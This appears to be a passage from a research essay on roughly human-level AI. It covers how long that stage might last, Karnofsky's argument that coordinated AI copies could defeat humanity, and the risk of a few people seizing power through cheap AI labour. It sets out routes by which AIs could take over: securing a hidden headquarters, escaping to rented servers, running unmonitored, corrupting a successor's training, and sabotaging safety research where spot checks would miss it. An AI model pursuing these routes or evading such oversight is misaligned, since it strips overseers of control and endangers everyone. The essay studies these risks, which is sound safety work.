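These equations describe how fast software improves, but they don't directly give the length of the intermediate regime. Most of them treat improvement as a growing number of AI researchers of unchanged quality. Taken literally, such a model implies that the regime never ends, because no single AI becomes better than a human researcher. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

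The duration also depends on how much software progress separates an AI that matches a capable researcher from one far beyond any human. Nobody has measured this gap, so the table covers three possible sizes, expressed as years of software progress at today's pace. The fading path uses invented exponents, λ = 0.7 and β = 1. Both the fading and accelerating paths start at today's pace, with a fixed supply of chips.

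| Size of the gap | Pace steadily doubled | Accelerating path of Chan and colleagues | Fading path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 3 years | 18 months | 17 months | 7 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 19 months | About 400 years |

The regime is short for any *r* if the gap is small, but its length depends almost entirely on *r* if the gap is large. The 400 years show how little progress a fading loop could make by itself. They are not a forecast, because companies would keep buying chips and hiring people. On the accelerating path, the size of the gap hardly matters because the formula goes to infinity at 19 months. If each training run took some minimum time, large gaps would take longer than that column shows.

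Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that today's language models will not lead to AI far beyond humans, but that a different kind of AI, closer to the way the brain learns, eventually will. Once that kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take very little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. A team of 100 people could do even 30 person-years of work in under four months. This AI would then roughly match human researchers only briefly, if at all, and reaching superintelligence would not require feedback from a growing AI workforce.

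Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People do science, engineering and politics with a learning system that evolved before any of those existed, which suggests that one fairly simple design can be enough for all of them. Language models, by contrast, have progressed through many thousands of person-years of work and a long series of modest improvements. Byrnes would answer that this pattern is specific to language models and is weak evidence about other designs. Nobody has built the AI he has in mind, so the size of its gap can't be checked.

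Even if he is right about the new design, there could still be an intermediate regime. Language models might match researchers first, stay near that level for years because their own gap is large, and then help find the design he expects. The regime would then end abruptly, with little warning from the trends that the growth models extrapolate.

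## Arguments about takeover by AIs of roughly human ability

The longer AI stays near human ability, the more it matters whether such AI could take over. Many arguments about takeover don't address this question because they assume an AI far more intelligent than any human. Nick Bostrom, for example, gave his imagined superintelligence "cognitive superpowers", such as hacking software across the world and designing weapons that could overpower any army. But in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which contains his estimate of 300 million copies, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs with merely human skills could still defeat humanity by rivalling it in numbers and resources.

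He left open whether AIs would want to defeat humanity. He asked readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and to consider who would win. He used "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Someone who thinks AIs would never try to do this can therefore still accept the whole argument.

### Karnofsky's four premises

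Karnofsky considers AIs with human-like skill, meaning that each can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. AI that is weaker than human researchers doesn't meet this standard. The agents in the shadow evaluations stopped exploring within a day, whereas a takeover would probably require following a secret plan for months or years. Even AI that matches researchers one for one may not be capable enough, because a takeover also requires persuasion, deception and logistics, and a model as good as strong machine-learning researchers at research could be bad at these.

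The argument also depends on there being a great many AIs. The copies in Karnofsky's scenario would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The chips that one developer had in 2025 would support between a few hundred thousand and a few tens of millions of AI researchers. That many AIs would make a large army but wouldn't rival humanity, so their population would have to grow before the argument works.

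This growth is supposed to come from ordinary work. AIs with the skills of well-paid scientists, programmers and traders could earn money to rent more chips and run more AIs, and their research could make each copy cheaper to run. Karnofsky thought the AIs could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. People would do much of the work of expanding it, because running more AIs would be profitable.

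The final premise is that the AIs coordinate against people. Karnofsky used it to answer readers who expect a balance of power among AIs that belong to rival companies and governments. Such a balance protects people only if some of the AIs side with them. If the AIs all side with each other, the outcome depends on how many AIs there are and what they control, compared with humans.

A takeover needs all four conditions only in the intermediate regime. Weaker AI can exist in huge numbers and earn money, but it lacks the skill. AI far beyond any human would have more than enough skill, and might not need a large population, years of earnings, or the help of other AIs. An instance that matches a capable person has roughly that person's chance of conquering the world alone, so instances at this level can take over only by working together.

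Karnofsky argued that because people could still switch off the servers, the AIs would first need a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into acquiring it for them, or use a company's own data center while faking the signs of normal work. A government might also agree to shelter them. From there they could earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons. He thought humans might hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries, especially while the scale of the threat was unclear.

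He expected some warning signs, such as individual AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubted they would be enough. He noted that in civil wars and revolutions, people mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

Karnofsky argued that running only a few AIs would not remove the danger. If people kept human-level AI on a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be an opportunity for any copy that escaped. He described this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The escaped copy could hack into or rent machines and multiply with little competition for server space.

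Criminals, rebels and foreign agents already do most of the things on Karnofsky's list, but millions of them have never done so together for years without someone changing sides. The argument therefore depends most on the premise that AIs would coordinate, and especially that they could do so better than people.

### Why copies might coordinate better than people

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) gives several reasons to expect this. It discusses emulations, which are software models that copy the behavior of particular human brains. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, somewhat as social insects do. In a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the same reasoning to intelligent software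 in general.

Suppose an operator saves an emulation's state while it is rested and concentrating well. For each short task, the operator starts a copy from the saved state, lets it finish, and deletes it. Every task then gets a worker at its peak, which Shulman thought might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. But this requires copies that accept deletion, and a copy that cared mainly about its own survival would rather escape.

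The same procedure produces workers who can trust each other. The operator tests one saved state exhaustively, using staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and every copy then starts with the loyalties found in testing. Experience might change those loyalties, so the copies agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with fresh ones. A group of any size could keep identical motives this way and cooperate without laws or contracts.

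Copying an AI would also copy its skills exactly. An operator could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods and use the best performer as the template for the next generation. A human expert has to teach colleagues slowly, and much of the expertise is lost.

Shulman expected competition to favor such groups. If copying drove the wages of emulations down to the price of the computing power they run on, even a modest productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid everyone else. It could also take risks that other societies would refuse. He imagined a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism would treat the loss as ordinary deletion and replace the lost emulations once it had built new hardware.

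Developers already run language models in much this way. They test one set of parameters, start every instance from it, and end each instance when its task is done, without asking for its consent. Most of the advantages Shulman described therefore go to whoever controls the saved state, which at present is a company and could be a few people within it. These advantages help AIs take over only if the tests missed something, such as a willingness to act against people when the chance comes, which every copy would then share.

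If each of 500 human conspirators has an independent 1% chance of informing the authorities, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. But 500 copies of one model in nearly the same situation wouldn't decide independently. If one copy would keep quiet, the others probably would too, so a plot among copies could grow without becoming much more likely to leak.

### How copies come apart, and how they fail together

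The economist Robin Hanson, who has also written at length about emulations, thought Shulman had underestimated the drawbacks of keeping values the same. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argued that copies assigned to different tasks adapt to those tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Starting every worker from a single template avoids this problem, but the template that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

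Frequently resetting copies of an AI keeps their motives the same but erases their memory of any takeover plan. Letting them run for months preserves that memory but gives their motives time to drift. The copies could leave notes for their successors, but people might read them, and the notes would help only if a fresh copy believed them. AI needs lasting memory to carry out long research projects, so the instances most capable of a long plot would also be those whose motives had the most time to diverge.

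Copies with identical values can still come into conflict. If two copies each want their own project to get more computing power, they have the same kind of goal but compete for the same chips. Shulman partly foresaw this, pointing out that an emulation that cares equally about its future copies would want them to care equally about each other, and so would have a reason to train them that way. A commenter on Hanson's post stated the requirement more exactly, saying that members must value the group's needs, as its leadership defines them, above their own lives, but may differ about everything else.

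Hanson also doubted that shared values matter as much as Shulman supposed. Even people who want the same thing can coordinate badly, because they know different things or can't agree on a plan. Values are more unified within one organism's brain than across a family or a species, and within a team or firm than across a nation or the world, which suggests that agreement gets harder to reach as groups grow. Contracts, property rights and trade already secure most of the gains from cooperation. He conceded that workers copied from one trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but saw no reason for this advantage to extend to a whole civilisation.

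His argument works better against superorganisms that absorb an economy than against a takeover. Rebels with very different aims have often joined forces against a government and fallen out after winning. Likewise, AIs would only need to agree that each would do better without human control. But such an alliance would have the same problems as human ones, including the chance that one party betrays the others for a better deal.

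Copies of a model share their mistakes as well as their motives. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident worked for days under the same false belief about how a program would score them. Defenders could exploit this by running the model thousands of times in simulated situations to learn which tricks fool it, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool most of them. But if defenders use the same model as a guard, it may overlook whatever the other copies overlook, or sympathise with them.

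### Whether people could still stop them

The premise about resources assumes that hundreds of millions of new workers could quickly find profitable work. A trading firm that received a million extra staff would first have to decide what they should do and how to keep them from undoing each other's work. AIs can manage other AIs, and research may be easier to divide among workers than most jobs. But new drugs and machines still have to pass through physical trials, regulators and factories, so it might take many years for a year of research by millions of AIs to earn much money. These delays would lengthen the time between human-level AI and an AI economy that rivals humanity's, giving people more time to notice what is happening.

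Rivalry between states could increase the danger. A government that saw another country approaching human-level AI would have strong reasons to steal the technology, sabotage it or rush to build its own. Research might move to guarded military sites with their own power supplies. An AI would find it harder to escape from such a site, but the site would also resemble the headquarters that the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario had to acquire in secret. A government in second place would probably spend little time on safety and might use its AI to develop weapons first. With such competition, a takeover might not require hundreds of millions of conspiring AIs, because a smaller number could seize what people had already built.

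People who are more optimistic about AI slightly above human level argue that it would have no body or legal rights. It would lose a physical fight, and even if it won, it would still need people to run the power stations, so a rational AI would behave. Other AIs could monitor it, and developers could reward those that report a plot. Several years might also pass between the first such AI and the mass production of capable robots, giving researchers time to test it thoroughly while a failed test would not be catastrophic.

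Pessimists answer that an AI doesn't need robots if it can pay or persuade people, and doesn't need to start a fight. It could copy itself to rented servers and sell its work. Because it would have no training costs to recover, it could charge less than the company that trained it, and it could take illegal jobs that companies refuse. Alternatively, it could stay inside the company, run without monitoring and interfere with the training of the next model. This interference is the more serious threat because the AI would need only the access it already has as a researcher, and its more capable successor could then complete the takeover.

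The danger might not end when a company catches its best model misbehaving. The company may depend on that model for most of its research, and may not know how to train a better-behaved one. If an escaped copy were also improving itself, the company would feel pressure to keep up by using the model it had just learned not to trust.

The two sides disagree more about what companies will do than about what is possible. Serious but affordable security could probably stop most takeover attempts by an AI at this level, and optimists assume that companies will have it in place by the time such AI exists. The July incident at OpenAI gives little reason for confidence that they will, although it was the kind of early failure that leads companies to improve.

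*How dangerous is human-level AI*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, asks what stops people from conquering the world. Many people don't want to rule, and others find ambition exhausting, but an AI may have neither limit. It would still face the risk of failure and competition from other AIs, since by the time one human-level AI exists, similar systems will already have taken the easy opportunities to make money. The essay concludes that AIs will probably think of taking over long before an attempt would be worthwhile for them.

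A commenter there added that luck matters, and imagined a thousand obstacles that each have a 1% chance of stopping a takeover attempt. One AI would get past all of them with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4%. Real attempts would not be independent, because copies tend to fail at the same obstacle and people would tighten security after each attempt they caught. But an AI would have better odds than these if it could wait for a good opportunity or learn from the failures of others.

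### Whether quality matters more than numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that counting copies misses what makes AI dangerous. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the book's website, argues that the hard part with computers is getting a machine to do something at all. Doing it fast and on a huge scale comes soon afterwards, as it did with calculators. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. So once AIs are clever enough that a million of them could take over, they expect a million to exist almost at once.

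They also doubt that one AI instance will ever be much like one person, so they are reluctant to compare the AI population with the human one. They think a superintelligence could build on human civilisation rather than start from nothing. It could use human computers and industrial machines, have existing robots build better ones, and order what it needed from DNA synthesis laboratories until it could do without people.

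Yudkowsky and Soares partly support Karnofsky, since they agree that large numbers of AIs would be easy to come by, but they disagree with him about how much ability a takeover requires. Their account of how AI would build up its own industry relies on a mind far better than any human's, so it provides little evidence about a million minds each as good as one capable researcher. If they are right that the quality of the minds decides whether a takeover succeeds, the intermediate regime is dangerous mainly because it may be short and lead to more dangerous AI.

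*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be*, on LessWrong, considers the case in which AI stays at roughly human level for a long time. It discusses Soares's suggestion that an early AI might find a way to kill everyone before it finds a way to improve itself. The essay's guess is that a colony of fast copies with identical values could develop the necessary technology without ever getting smarter. Running the colony might also take much less computing power than training a better model, which would give an escaped AI a realistic chance of obtaining enough.

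One reader objected that such a colony is no longer human-level, because an AI equal to all of humanity combined, with perfect coordination, is already a superintelligence. The reader added that the first real human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person. The objection to the label is fair, and it shows why parity between one AI instance and one human is a poor guide to the power of the whole group. The essay's greater weakness is its assumption that fast simulated laboratories would probably be enough to develop the colony's technology. Research on AI already depends heavily on experiments, and those run on computers. Work on new materials or organisms also needs physical experiments, and fast thinking shortens the wait for them only to the extent that simulations are accurate.

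### Ruling people before being able to do without them

AIs that defeated humanity would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips. If they killed everyone before they could supply these themselves, they would eventually stop running. Ajeya Cotra therefore treats self-sufficient AI as a separate milestone, which she discusses with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans*. Her test is whether the AIs could carry on if a plague killed every human. They would have to run the power plants, repair whatever broke and, to grow, mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make chips from it.

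Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They agree that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the robots mostly lack good enough AI, which further progress would supply. Lee blames their hardware, citing hands with poor touch, short battery life and motors that wear out. He has followed a company whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he first saw them. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere.

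Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that automating this work would be very profitable, so companies will train AIs on it, and that more intelligent AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. She adds that AI far beyond humans might not need robots, because it might instead invent small, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. AIs of roughly human ability could not do this unless having many of them made up for their lower ability.

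A takeover requires much less than self-sufficiency, since rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers they could not replace. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI better than the best human experts at remote work could probably use human labor to build robots for itself, whether or not it had already taken over.

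An AI that needs people's labor has a strong reason not to kill them but a weaker reason not to rule them, because workers can bargain only if enough of them can refuse together. A general strike at power plants and chip factories would stop the AIs, but it would also cut off hospitals and food supplies, and the AIs could reward those who kept working. Dependence on people also restrains an AI only if it understands that dependence and cares about its own future. An AI that misjudged how much it needed people could still do enormous damage.

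The number of people that AIs depend on therefore matters a great deal. AIs could hardly force tens of millions of people to work without anyone noticing, but if they needed only a few thousand, they might get by with a small group that they had threatened or won over. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She finds it plausible that a large, heavily automated AI civilisation could manage with thousands. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. Even if a mine in Chile needs a person on site for only 1% of the work, somebody has to be there. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of production and track how many people it needs over time.

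In her Planned Obsolescence post on adequacy, parity and supremacy, she describes takeover as trivial once AIs reach supremacy in AI production, when human help would only slow the factories down and every country would rely on a fully automated military. She expects AI research to go from parity to supremacy within about a year, and AIs to spread through mines, power plants and chip factories only after that. If she is right about the order, AIs of roughly human ability would still depend on people, and only their more capable successors would become self-sufficient.

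### The same AIs as safety researchers

AI of this level could also be humanity's best chance to make later AI safe, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety*. He expects large amounts of fast, high-quality AI labor to speed up progress in capabilities. If safety work can't use such labor to a similar degree, and the problem of making AI safe is fairly hard, he thinks disaster is likely unless people hold capabilities back substantially. His *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes this mismatch as huge numbers of very smart AIs advancing capabilities while safety work waits for slow humans.

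In *AI for AI safety*, he proposes building a second feedback loop, in which AI labor improves safety and better safety lets people use more capable AI for further safety work. He says this loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it, and he describes a "sweet spot" for doing so. This sweet spot can exist only if AIs can do important safety research before they can overpower the people checking it. The intermediate regime is a natural candidate, because its AIs can do large amounts of skilled work but still depend on people for servers, power and repairs. The arguments that AIs at this level would lose a fight therefore also suggest that people could put them to work.

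Cotra calls the period "crunch time". She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AIs for their own safety work. Rob Wiblin, who recorded the interview with her in October 2025, adds in his summary that none of the companies had committed to a particular share of AI labor. The lack of a commitment could be harmful, since a competitor might use AI labor on capabilities for every hour that a company uses it on safety.

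The difficulty is that people would have to trust the AIs whose trustworthiness is in question. Cotra argues that if people check everything the AIs do, they slow the work to roughly human speed, but if they don't, they may hand the AIs the power to take over. Suppose the AIs produce 10,000 pieces of safety research and sabotage ten of them. Staff who check a random 1%, and always recognise sabotage, have only about a 10% chance of finding any. Checking 10% raises the chance to 65%, but takes ten times as many people.

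People could improve those odds by checking the most dangerous pieces first and having weaker models that they already trust read the rest. It could also help that all the copies have the same parameters, because proof that even one copy sabotaged its work would cast suspicion on the whole model. Cotra hopes for a combination of methods, including *control* (safeguards meant to work even if the AI is trying to get around them) and *interpretability* (tools for examining what happens inside a model), that is good enough for people to rely on the AIs' output without checking every piece.

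Honest AIs might still do alignment research badly. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats this research as an especially important use of AI labor and examines the different ways automating it could fail. A commenter on the LessWrong version suggested that capabilities research may be easier to automate. Developers can recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but a serious alignment failure may leave no second chance. The commenter concluded that hard work on automating alignment can't remove this risk, and that society would have to slow capabilities research through law or social pressure.

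The controlled tests give this worry some support. Agents do best where a program can score the result, and capability gains are easier to score than judgements about whether a model is safe. Anthropic's experiment with a weak supervisor showed that researchers can turn some alignment problems into scored tasks, but a high score was little evidence of whether the method would work on a production model. The first safety research that AIs can do in bulk may therefore be building tests, hunting for security holes and monitoring other agents. This work is useful, particularly for keeping a takeover from succeeding, but people would still have to judge whether a more capable successor can be trusted.

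### How takeover differs across the three regimes

| | AI that lags researchers | Intermediate regime | AI far beyond any human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could attempt it | People using AI as a tool; AIs alone could do local damage | Many copies acting together, probably with human helpers, or a few that corrupt the training of a successor | A single system, or a few |
| How visible it would be | Usually visible, because the agents make mistakes and get stuck | Purchases, messages and recruits leave traces, but ordinary AI activity could hide them | Possibly invisible until people could no longer respond |
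| What could stop it | Withdrawing human direction or switching off the servers | Monitoring, limits on computing power, AIs that report others, and human workers who refuse | Mostly measures that people took beforehand, above all giving the AI acceptable goals |

A takeover by AIs of roughly human ability would involve many actors and take time, so people would have more chances to interrupt it than they would against a superintelligence. But it would look much like the normal business of a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. Such agents may legitimately rent servers, move money and hire people through the internet, so investigators would have to recognise the purpose behind many innocent-looking steps.

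Corrupting a successor would leave much less evidence than an escape or an attack. A few instances that prepare training data or write the code for a training run might be enough, and their work would go through the same reviews as everyone else's. The attempt would begin in the intermediate regime and succeed only after it, when people had lost most of their ways to stop it. So a developer that watches only for escapes and attacks could see neither during this period and still train a model that later takes over.

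## Arguments about a few people gaining power through cheap AI labour

Cheap AI labour could be dangerous even without an AI takeover, because a president, a general or a chief executive whose AIs do exactly what they are told would need far fewer people to go along with a plan.

### Labour as a check on power

Rulers have always needed other people to fight, collect taxes and run offices, and those people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that this need spreads power through society, even under dictators. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn the dismissal into a national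 scandal. If obedient AIs had held the first two posts, there would have been no refusals to add to the scandal.

AI can remove this check even if it is somewhat worse than these people, because the alternative is staff who refuse to work. If a company's AIs could produce only a tenth of its research alone, a chief executive whose staff rejected an order and walked out would have to listen to them. If the AIs could produce 70% of it, an executive who badly wanted the order carried out might accept losing the rest.

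A plan that needs fewer people also has fewer potential whistleblowers. If each person had a 1% chance of informing, a plot among 500 people would almost certainly leak. A plot among five people and 50,000 AI instances would have a 95% chance of staying secret, assuming none of the AIs reported it.

An AI that matches researchers may still be unable to replace a soldier or a tax inspector, so the check would probably weaken at different times in different places. It would weaken first in AI companies, since research is the work they are automating, then in government offices, and last in armies. Forethought mostly considers AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development and can control robots that replace soldiers, which puts it beyond the intermediate regime. It describes three mechanisms that could lead to a coup. They require different levels of ability, but Forethought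 says they all need AI much more capable than the models of April 2025.

### AI loyal to one person or office

The simplest mechanism is an AI workforce that openly obeys whoever leads the institution. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, since courts, legislators and the public will want AIs in government to follow the law, but it worries about how those demands could fail. In one of its scenarios, an AI company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some human engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. In another, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

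Better rules are hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority and the law is often unclear. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each claim that the other is acting illegally. An AI may also have less information about the situation than a human officer would, and a leader could give it false reports. With enough computing power, a leader could even try thousands of legal arguments on a private copy of the AI and keep the one that works, which isn't possible with a human general.

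This mechanism needs AI that can do a whole job without supervision, but the work doesn't have to be brilliant. AI that lags human staff can already help a ruler read messages, censor posts and pick out opponents, though officials still have to run the system and act on its results. If each AI instance matched a human researcher, a chief executive could do without most researchers, and a president could do without many officials if the AI were equally good at office work. Replacing soldiers would also require robots with a wider range of abilities than an AI researcher has, though they wouldn't need to be better than human soldiers.

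### Hidden loyalties

An AI could also appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else, as a human spy does. People can already build a *backdoor* into a model that makes it misbehave when it receives a particular input. A secret loyalty, as Forethought uses the term, is more demanding than a backdoor because the AI has to pursue its hidden master's interests in situations nobody planned for and still pass every test.

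Creating an AI secretly loyal to one person would have taken a lot of skilled technical work in 2025, so colleagues would probably have noticed. A chief executive whose researchers were obedient AIs could order them to do it. Each model could then pass the loyalty on when it helped to train its successor, until a later model ran government offices or designed weapons. The loyalty would have been built in at a company years before an army inspected the model it was buying.

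The length of this chain is also a weakness. If a loyalty has an 80% chance of surviving each new generation undetected and intact, it has only about a 33% chance of surviving five. An executive caught at any stage would face ruin or prison. Lagging AI can't do enough of the research for the plan to work without human accomplices. AI at parity could, but outside auditors would then have a fair chance of finding the loyalty, because their AIs would be about as good as the ones that hid it. The mechanism is most dangerous when one developer is so far ahead that nobody else can check its models.

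### Exclusive access to the best models

The third mechanism is exclusive access to the most capable models, which a few people could use to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into computers, even if the army and the government used no AI. When Forethought wrote, employees of AI companies could use versions of new models with few safety restrictions, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects both groups to lose access, because companies will withhold dangerous abilities from the public and researchers will not need the models once AIs do the research. Executives could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, for example by claiming that it makes them more productive. They could also hide what their models can do, since no law at the time required them to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

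Much of this argument relies on AI that is far better than people at strategy, persuasion or weapons design. If AI only matches human experts, exclusive access to it mostly gives a small group many ordinary experts. That helps little with choosing a political strategy, because 20,000 capable advisers may not give better advice than twenty. It helps much more with searching software for security holes, because AI instances can divide up the search and test what they find. So hacking is the part of this mechanism most likely to work with AI at this level.

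Forethought also describes a coup in which the plotters hack an automated army, disable some of its robots and command the rest. If one company's AIs had designed most of the robots, many would share the same flaws. However skilled the hackers were, they couldn't use this route until armies depended on robots.

### Wealth and national power

A small group could also gain power legally by owning the AIs that replace paid workers. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to human labour. If AI companies took over a tenth of that, they would collect about $5 trillion a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that as labour's share of income shrinks, more income goes to people who own capital and land, and others can no longer regain influence by working. Parity in research alone wouldn't cause this, since most paid work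 isn't research.

Faster growth makes an early start more valuable. If two economies both double every eight years and one is a year ahead, the leader is about 9% larger. If both later double every two years, the same one-year lead makes it 41% larger, and if they double every year, twice as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the leader could secure its position by buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, or by building solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear.

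Governments could break up a company that grew this powerful, but Forethought notes that antitrust cases often take years and that US law permits a monopoly that hasn't behaved anti-competitively. A company with a large industrial base might be able to use it to make weapons if challenged. That would depend on factories and robots that need few human workers, so it would come well after the intermediate regime.

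Chan and colleagues worry that an intelligence explosion could turn one state's modest lead over another in military research or operations into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first, while they still could. A small lead could therefore be dangerous even if it would never have become decisive.

### What a four-month lead is worth

A hypothetical case shows how one company's lead could grow. A leading developer and three rivals each employ 2,000 researchers and own the same number of chips. The leader reaches per-instance parity four months before the others. One of the lower estimates of how many AI researchers a large developer could run, based on what GPT-5.6 Sol spent in its shadow evaluation, was 200,000. If the leader uses only a tenth of that capacity for research, it gains 20,000 AI researchers, which brings its effective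 workforce to 22,000, compared with 6,000 people at its three rivals combined.

Having eleven times the workforce doesn't make progress eleven times faster. Suppose that progress grows with the square root of the workforce, which is a guess that allows for duplicated work and scarce experiments:

√(22,000 / 2,000) = √11 ≈ 3.3

The leader now makes as much progress in four months as it used to make in 13. Its rivals, still at the old pace, spend those four months getting to where the leader was at the start. By then, they are behind by 13 months of progress at the old pace.

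The rivals then get 20,000 AI researchers each and speed up by the same factor. From that point they stay four months behind the leader, but four months of work now produces more than three times as much progress as before.

| Case | Gap when the leader reaches parity | Gap when rivals reach parity | Gap a year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals four months behind, equal chips | 4 months | 13 months | 13 months |
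| Rivals one month behind, equal chips | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| Rivals four months behind, leader has twice the chips | 4 months | 18 months | 34 months |

The gaps are in months of progress at the old pace. A rival that catches up within a month limits the leader's gain to about three months, less than the four months that separated the companies before anyone automated research. An advantage in chips is more serious, because it keeps widening the gap after everyone has reached parity. A leader that used its early months to raise money and buy chips could move from the first row of the table towards the last.

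Chan and colleagues report that METR's time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. At that pace, a model four months ahead of its rivals can handle tasks about 2.5 times as long, and one 13 months ahead can handle tasks about 20 times as long. Such a lead would be a large advantage in research or hacking, but it wouldn't by itself let a company overpower a state.

Forethought considers a much bigger jump, citing Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone delivers three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AIs fully automate AI research. About three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from ChatGPT. Three years of progress in four months is nine times the old pace, which under the square-root rule would take 81 times the original workforce, or 162,000 researchers. The leader in the example could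 run that many only by giving research most of its capacity. Davidson's estimate also assumes the AIs improve along the way, whereas the example keeps them at human level. If the AIs improve quickly, the gap keeps growing even between companies with equal chips, because each month brings more progress than the last.

### Whether rivals and institutions could keep up

Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. They cite an Epoch AI finding from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If this continues, anyone who can download a model will have one as good as the best closed models were four months earlier, so no group will keep a particular ability to itself for long.

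The lag between released models leaves out the time a company uses a model before releasing it. According to Forethought, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Adding three months of internal use to the four-month lag would make the real lag about seven months, which at the faster pace in the example is worth 23 months of progress at the old pace. A downloaded model also comes without chips. A university that can run 200 instances of a parity-level model has gained the equivalent of a good research group, but the developer has 20,000 instances. The four-month lag is good evidence that nobody will monopolise a given level of ability for years, but it is much less reassuring about what a group with a lot of chips could do in a few months.

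Several companies own large numbers of chips, however, and this protects people more in the intermediate regime than it would later. When all the companies' AIs are about equally good, a company's power depends heavily on how many instances it can run. A company with a fifth of the chips would be outnumbered four to one once the others caught up, so it would struggle to overpower them even if it moved first. If one company had AI far beyond any human, its rivals' larger number of instances might not help them.

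Forethought doubts that several leading developers will remain. The cost of developing a frontier model was growing 2.5-fold a year, and a US congressional commission had called for a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. But other evidence suggests that several could remain. In a dataset that Forethought cites, only four groups produced the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty did after that. The computing power needed to match a given model was also falling threefold a year, and rivals might steal what they couldn't afford to develop.

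Keeping the number of companies high does not reduce the concentration of power inside each one. A head of state might also gain control over all of them at once. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules for slowing AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. Competing companies check each other only if they can find out what the others are doing and are free to respond.

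Courts, legislatures, auditors and journalists could use the same AIs to defend themselves. Forethought recommends giving company boards, many employees, auditors and legislators from several parties the same level of AI access as executives and heads of state. This could work well at per-instance parity, because examining a developer's records doesn't require exceptional ability, and a few thousand competent instances could read far more of them than an oversight body's human staff could.

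The weakness is that institutions don't speed up just because their staff have better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. At the faster pace in the example, a 15-day wait delays as much progress as a 50-day wait used to. They also imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

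Overseers also need AIs they can trust. If they use a model from the company they are investigating, a hidden loyalty could make it overlook what they are looking for. They can avoid this by using a competitor's model, if one is nearly as good. Rivals that catch up quickly therefore limit the leader's advantage and also give overseers a model for investigating the leader.

### How long armies and agencies would take to change

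Automated armies take years to design, test and build, and government agencies are slow to replace their computer systems. If the intermediate regime lasts only a year or two, most soldiers and officials at the end of it will still be humans who can refuse orders.

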